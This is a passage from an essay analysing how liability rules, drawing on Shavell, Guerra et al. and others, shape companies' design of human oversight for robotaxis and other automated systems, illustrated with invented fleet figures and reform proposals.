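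Green would still keep people in some decisions. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the planned form of oversight works in practice, and that the public should be able to review the evidence. A robotaxi company could produce this evidence quite cheaply by slipping recorded questions with known answers into its agents' normal queue, including some about school buses, and publishing how often the agents answer them wrong. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures.

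## How liability rules change what operators see and control

A robotaxi company that tests its agents with recorded questions may find that they need better screens or more time to answer. It is more likely to pay for these improvements if it must also pay for injuries caused by wrong answers. Much of the economic work on how liability affects spending on safety builds on models by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

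### Strict liability and negligence

In Shavell's basic model, a company spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that causes harm h. Spending more makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

Under strict liability, the company pays h after every accident. Its own expected costs are then also x + p(x)h, so the best level of care costs it the least. Under negligence, the court works out that level, and the company pays only if it took less care. Both rules should produce the same level of care if courts judge correctly and the company can pay.

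Negligence and strict liability affect the amount of activity differently, as Shavell discusses in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a company that takes proper care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to run fewer trips or send fewer risky questions to its remote staff. Strict liability gives it a reason to do both, because it pays for those accidents too. Shavell's comparison leaves out the cost of lawyers and courts, a large omission because even small robotaxi claims can be expensive to resolve.

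### An invented fleet

The following figures are invented. A robotaxi fleet makes one million help requests a year, and remote agents give dangerous wrong answers to 20 of them. Each causes $500,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A better display and more time per question would cut the dangerous answers to five and cost $3 million a year. Harm would fall by $7.5 million a year, so the change is worth making.

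The company, however, compares the $3 million with its own share of the $7.5 million. It gains from acting only if it bears more than 40% of the harm. Its share could easily be lower than the share it legally owes. If it owes 80% of the damages but only half of the injured people prove their claims, it bears exactly 40% and has no financial reason to act.

Now suppose the agents work for a contractor, and the company makes them tick a box before each answer to confirm that they have checked the scene. This sign-off prevents no mistakes, but juries put more of the fault on the agents and the contractor, and the company's share falls from 80% to 20%. (The table assumes that every victim proves the claim and that the sign-off itself costs nothing.)

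| Company's choice | Harm | Company's bill, including safety spending | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| Better display and more time | $2.5 million | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Sign-off only | $10 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Both | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | $5.5 million |

The sign-off saves the company $6 million without preventing any harm. Once the company has the sign-off, it would not buy the better display, because the display would cost $3 million and save it only $1.5 million in damages.

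A sign-off alone would probably cut the company's share by much less than the fall from 80% to 20%. In Awad and Levine's second experiment, blame for the machine fell by about a fifth when a human was present and also failed. The same proportional fall would take the company's share from 80% to 63%. The sign-off would then save the company $1.7 million, but the display would still be worth buying. If only half of the victims could prove their claims, the 63% would fall to about 31%, and the company would keep the old display. Blame ratings are not damages, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that a sign-off is most harmful where injured people already struggle to get compensation.

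A well-enforced negligence standard changes the result. Reasonable care includes spending $3 million to prevent $7.5 million of harm, so a company without the display is negligent regardless of what its agents signed. If the court keeps the company's share at 80% for that reason, the company owes $8 million without the display. With the display, it spends $3 million and owes nothing for its own conduct. The company would buy the display if it expected to bear just over 30% of the original harm without it, whereas under strict liability its share would have to exceed 40%.

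That lower threshold depends on the company paying for all 20 wrong answers. If courts held it liable only for the 15 that the display would have prevented, the threshold would return to 40%. A negligence rule also leaves the victims of the other five mistakes worse off, because they can recover damages only by proving that an agent was careless.

Enforcing the standard well is difficult. A claimant has to find out that a better display was available, what it cost and how often agents were wrong. A court that sees only trained agents and signed confirmations may conclude that the company was careful. Regulators have the same difficulty, according to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. They can check that a company assigned and trained somebody to oversee a system, but not whether that person can really overrule it. (Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in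 the subject.)

### Defendants who cannot pay

A person with $30,000 has the same financial reason to avoid a $100,000 liability as to avoid a $30,000 one, as Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In his model, people with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and take more as their wealth rises. A negligence rule works better because proper care lets people escape liability entirely, so they begin to take full care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they could cause.

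An agent with $20,000 in savings could pay at most 4% of the cost of a $500,000 injury. Fear of dismissal or prosecution may still make the agent careful, but it doesn't let them buy a better display. A contractor with $1 million and no insurance would pay at most a tenth of the fleet's $10 million in harm, and it cannot redesign another company's software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in AI systems generally, where the supervisor who approves the last step can be liable while the designer of the part that caused the error is not.

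One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to parties who have assets and can control what the injurer does. A robotaxi company that writes the remote agents' scripts and times their answers fits that description, but the staffing agency that employs them may not.

Another remedy is compulsory insurance, which works only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. In Shavell's example, an insurer cannot tell how well a nuclear power company trains its operators, so full insurance weakens the company's reason to train them. An insurer could easily check whether a remote centre has the new display, but it would be harder to check whether agents have time to look at it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets, even when it would be better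 to let them operate.

### Making the manufacturer pay for the rest

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule for robots that people partly control. Operators pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and careless victims can lose some or all of their compensation. The manufacturer pays whenever neither the operator nor the victim was negligent, even if the robot had no defect.

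Their model gives the expected harm as (wz/r)p(x, y)L, where w and z measure how much the operator and the victim do, x and y are their levels of care, L is the loss from an accident, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. Operators and victims take proper care to avoid liability. The manufacturer therefore expects to pay for every remaining accident, and chooses r to minimise r + (wz/r)pL. It increases research spending until another dollar would reduce expected harm by only a dollar.

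The manufacturer can pass on the cost of the remaining accidents by charging for each mile or operation, which discourages operators from overusing the robot. Guerra and colleagues think this works better than making operators pay for those accidents directly, since operators cannot easily judge a robot's hidden flaws and so cannot easily demand a lower price for them.

The model fits remote oversight imperfectly. It assumes that better technology makes human care less effective because the machine replaces the person, but a better display makes the person's care more effective. The model also treats the operator as a single party who can always take proper care, whereas a remote agent may work for one company, use another's display and miss a hazard despite trying hard. If a court finds that miss negligent, the manufacturer pays nothing under the rule. Guerra and colleagues list ignoring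 a robot's alerts as an example of operator negligence, so a manufacturer could protect itself by sending so many alerts that an operator is bound to ignore one.

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell models a world where all cars drive themselves and finds that strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave accident risks where they would be with no liability. He instead proposes strict liability with the damages paid to the state. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would receive nothing and so would have no reason to sue.

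### Screens, staffing and requests for help

These models can be used to predict how a company would design a remote worker's job.

A company that must pay for a remote operator's wrong answers has a reason to show the operator the camera view that matters and to mark old images as old. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that effective oversight may depend on such features, including clear visualisations, warnings and indications of the system's uncertainty. If the company expects to blame the operator instead, it has a reason to show everything, because its lawyers can then say that a cyclist the operator missed was visible in one of nine open camera views. A court could discourage this by asking what a careful person would have noticed in the time available.

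Reducing staff saves wages immediately, while an overloaded agent's mistake costs money later, if at all. In the invented fleet, an extra 30 seconds for each request would add up to about 8,300 hours a year, or roughly $330,000 at $40 an hour. That is less than the harm from one wrong answer. But if the company pays a contractor a fixed price per answer, the contractor pays for the extra time and the company gets much of the benefit.

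Liability could also change how often the software asks for help. Ideally, it would ask whenever a person is more likely to be right. If the company bears 80% of the harm from the software's mistakes but only 20% of the harm from answers an agent signed, it pays less in damages if the software asks, even when the agent is almost four times as likely as the software to make a dangerous mistake. Where product claims are too expensive to bring but an agent's carelessness is easy to prove, the company could instead pay less by letting the software guess.

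Guerra and colleagues expect their rule to improve record-keeping, because manufacturers would install black boxes and decision logs to prove that operators were negligent. These manufacturers would have a strong reason to record when the operator clicked, but less reason to record that the picture the operator saw was blurred. Logs can also harm the company that keeps them, as Tesla found in the Key Largo case. Companies that fear this may keep less data unless the law requires them to keep it.

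### When a control creates liability

A company can also reduce its liability by taking controls away from its remote staff. Suppose in another invented fleet, ten shuttles a year each head towards a collision that would cause $500,000 of harm. A remote supervisor with a stop button prevents eight of the collisions and carelessly misses two. The company owes $1 million for the supervisor's negligence. If it removes the button, all ten collisions happen and the harm rises to $5 million. But the supervisor is no longer negligent, because they have no way to stop the shuttles. The company owes nothing unless the victims can prove that the design was defective or that removing the button was negligent.

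The proposed Part 108, which leaves drone coordinators without manual controls, and Britain's narrow definition of self-driving both create a weaker form of this incentive.

Courts can counter the incentive to remove a shuttle's remote stop button by comparing the shuttle with one that still has the button. In Texas, a design defect claim requires evidence of a safer alternative design, and a button that the company used until last year is good evidence of one. The comparison will not always favour the button, because a remote worker who relies on a delayed picture can stop a shuttle on a railway crossing and cause a collision that the software would have avoided.

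Both dangers come from making liability depend on whether a person was in a position to act, but they call for different remedies. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that as long as the person involved in the moment is liable, designers have a reason to include someone even if that person has "no effective means of affecting the actual decision". They also list ways the law pushes people out of the loop, such as standards of care that only software can meet.

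### What companies have actually done

Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that no legal system has adopted their rule and that they can offer only "theoretical conjectures" about how it would work. The predictions about displays, staffing and stop buttons are no better tested.

Evidence from other fields suggests that legal rules influence where companies put people. Crootof and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, a warning system at Duke University. Under American law, software that supports a health professional's decision can avoid the approval process for medical devices, and the Duke team worked with officials to make sure its system qualified for this exemption. IDx-DR, by contrast, diagnoses without a clinician, and its maker carries malpractice insurance for that reason. Neither example shows whether patients became safer, and Duke was responding to an approval rule rather than to liability.

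Companies can take people out of decisions to save money, even when liability rules don't push them to. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube took down 6.1 million videos under its community rules, about 94% of them after automated flagging. American law generally protects platforms that remove lawful content, so YouTube had little legal reason to pay people to check each decision.

The closest examples in remote and automated operations are the second checks that Uber and Sky Elements introduced after their accidents. But both companies had also lost permission to operate and received a lot of bad publicity, so their changes cannot show what the threat of damages achieved.

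No published study appears to have measured whether a change in liability altered remote workers' displays, override controls, workloads or logs, or how often they received help requests from machines. Researchers could usefully compare similar fleets launched before and after the cut-off date in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, if the companies gave them access to the records.

### Proposals for reform

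A good liability rule would make the company that chooses the display, controls and staffing pay for enough of the harm that it gains by preventing it. The amount the company owes would also not change merely because it added a person with no power to intervene or removed a useful control. None of the main proposals fully meets both requirements.

Koopman and the law professor William Widen want statutes to treat the automated system as a "computer driver" that can be negligent, and to hold the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. A court would ask whether the car drove at least as carefully as an attentive, unimpaired person would have. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman argues that product liability should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes. In a negligence claim, the claimant could rely on a video of the car instead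 of an expensive investigation of its software. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), Widen and Koopman add that the new category would keep liability with the states by avoiding arguments over whether a law regulates drivers or equipment.

Guerra and colleagues argue that negligence has no meaning for a robot, because it only executes an algorithm. That is true of the robot's state of mind, but a court can still compare the car's driving with a careful driver's. In a case like the one in Austin, a careful driver would have waited for the bus, so the manufacturer would be liable whatever the remote agent had answered.

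The rule's main weakness is that a manufacturer owes nothing once its car drives as well as a careful human, even if a cheap improvement would prevent more injuries. The rule must also prevent companies from shifting fault to a person during a handover. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, also by Widen and Koopman, proposes rules on when responsibility passes between the machine and a human driver, and limits on blaming the human. Those rules would have to cover remote assistants too, or a company could still avoid liability by blaming an assistant's answer.

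A reform could protect workers by excusing those whose oversight was only nominal, much as the Law Commission proposed for remote drivers in criminal cases. But an employer is ordinarily vicariously liable only if the worker was negligent, so the statute would have to make the employer pay even when the worker was not. It would also have to treat a company that controls a contractor's staff as their employer.

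Making the employer liable even when it was not at fault would remove most of the value of a sign-off, because blaming the agent would no longer reduce what the employer owes. The objection is that the employer would pay for some accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and might replace its remote staff with software to avoid the rule. To prevent that substitution, the same liability would have to apply when the software acts alone.

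**Mandatory intervention data.** The law could require companies to report how many requests their staff answer, how long the answers take, how many machines each person handles and how often staff answer test questions wrongly. It could also require them to save what the agent's screen showed. These records can change incentives by making claims easier to prove. In the first invented fleet, if three-quarters of victims could prove their claims instead of half, the company's share of the harm would rise from 40% to 60%, and the display would be worth buying.

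A regulator could meet the objections that companies raised with Senator Markey by setting common definitions and keeping the most sensitive details confidential. Publishing only the number of requests for help creates a harder problem, because it may encourage a company to make its software request help less often, even when the software needs it. Regulators would also need to see the mistakes the software made without requesting help.

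Bauer suggests that a company selling human oversight could promise to pay its client if the oversight fails. If the client can prove only half of the failures, the payment must be twice the loss for the client to break even on average. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment that large. American courts generally do not enforce agreed damages that work as a penalty, while English courts enforce them if they protect a legitimate interest and are not out of all proportion to it. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised working human oversight as such an interest. The promise would also protect only the client, so an injured pedestrian would still need to sue.

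**Staffing limits.** Limiting the number of machines per person prevents the worst overload without waiting for a lawsuit, but it could be expensive. A limit of 20 vehicles per agent would require Waymo to have about 150 agents on duty, more than double the current 70 or so. The right number depends on how often the vehicles need help and how good the controls are, so a fixed limit could burden a company with reliable software and still permit overload at a company with a bad interface. A limit on how long vehicles wait for help would address the danger more directly, and companies would have to meet it during a power cut as well as on an ordinary day. Shavell warns that safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and that a company that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains.

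Crootof and colleagues warn lawmakers against adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They recommend that lawmakers specify what the person is there to do and regulate the technology along with the person's abilities and the organisation around them, using lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A regulator following this advice would test an agent's answers on the actual workstation, with a realistic delay and workload. The main drawback is the expertise required, because a test designed for robotaxis would not suit drone fleets or telesurgery. The test would also need repeating whenever a software update changed the job.

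*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) proposes a statute that would move liability from the person supervising an AI system to those who design, test and manage it. A regulator would enforce the duties, and injured people could also sue. Tschider is particularly concerned about contracts and manuals that require users to correct a system they cannot understand, and then limit the company's liability when those users fail. Such terms do not normally bind a pedestrian who never agreed to them, but they can decide whether a robotaxi company or its contractor pays.

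Tschider thought in 2024 that people injured in Tesla crashes were unlikely to win lawsuits against the company, partly because its manuals made drivers responsible for supervising the car. The Key Largo verdict a year later shows that a jury can find against Tesla despite those instructions, though Tesla has appealed. Her proposal would make such a result depend less on the jury. However, she accepts that even designers cannot always explain why a complex AI system made a decision. Courts might therefore check whether the company had completed the required tests and reviews, and a company could complete them all and still give its remote staff a poor display.
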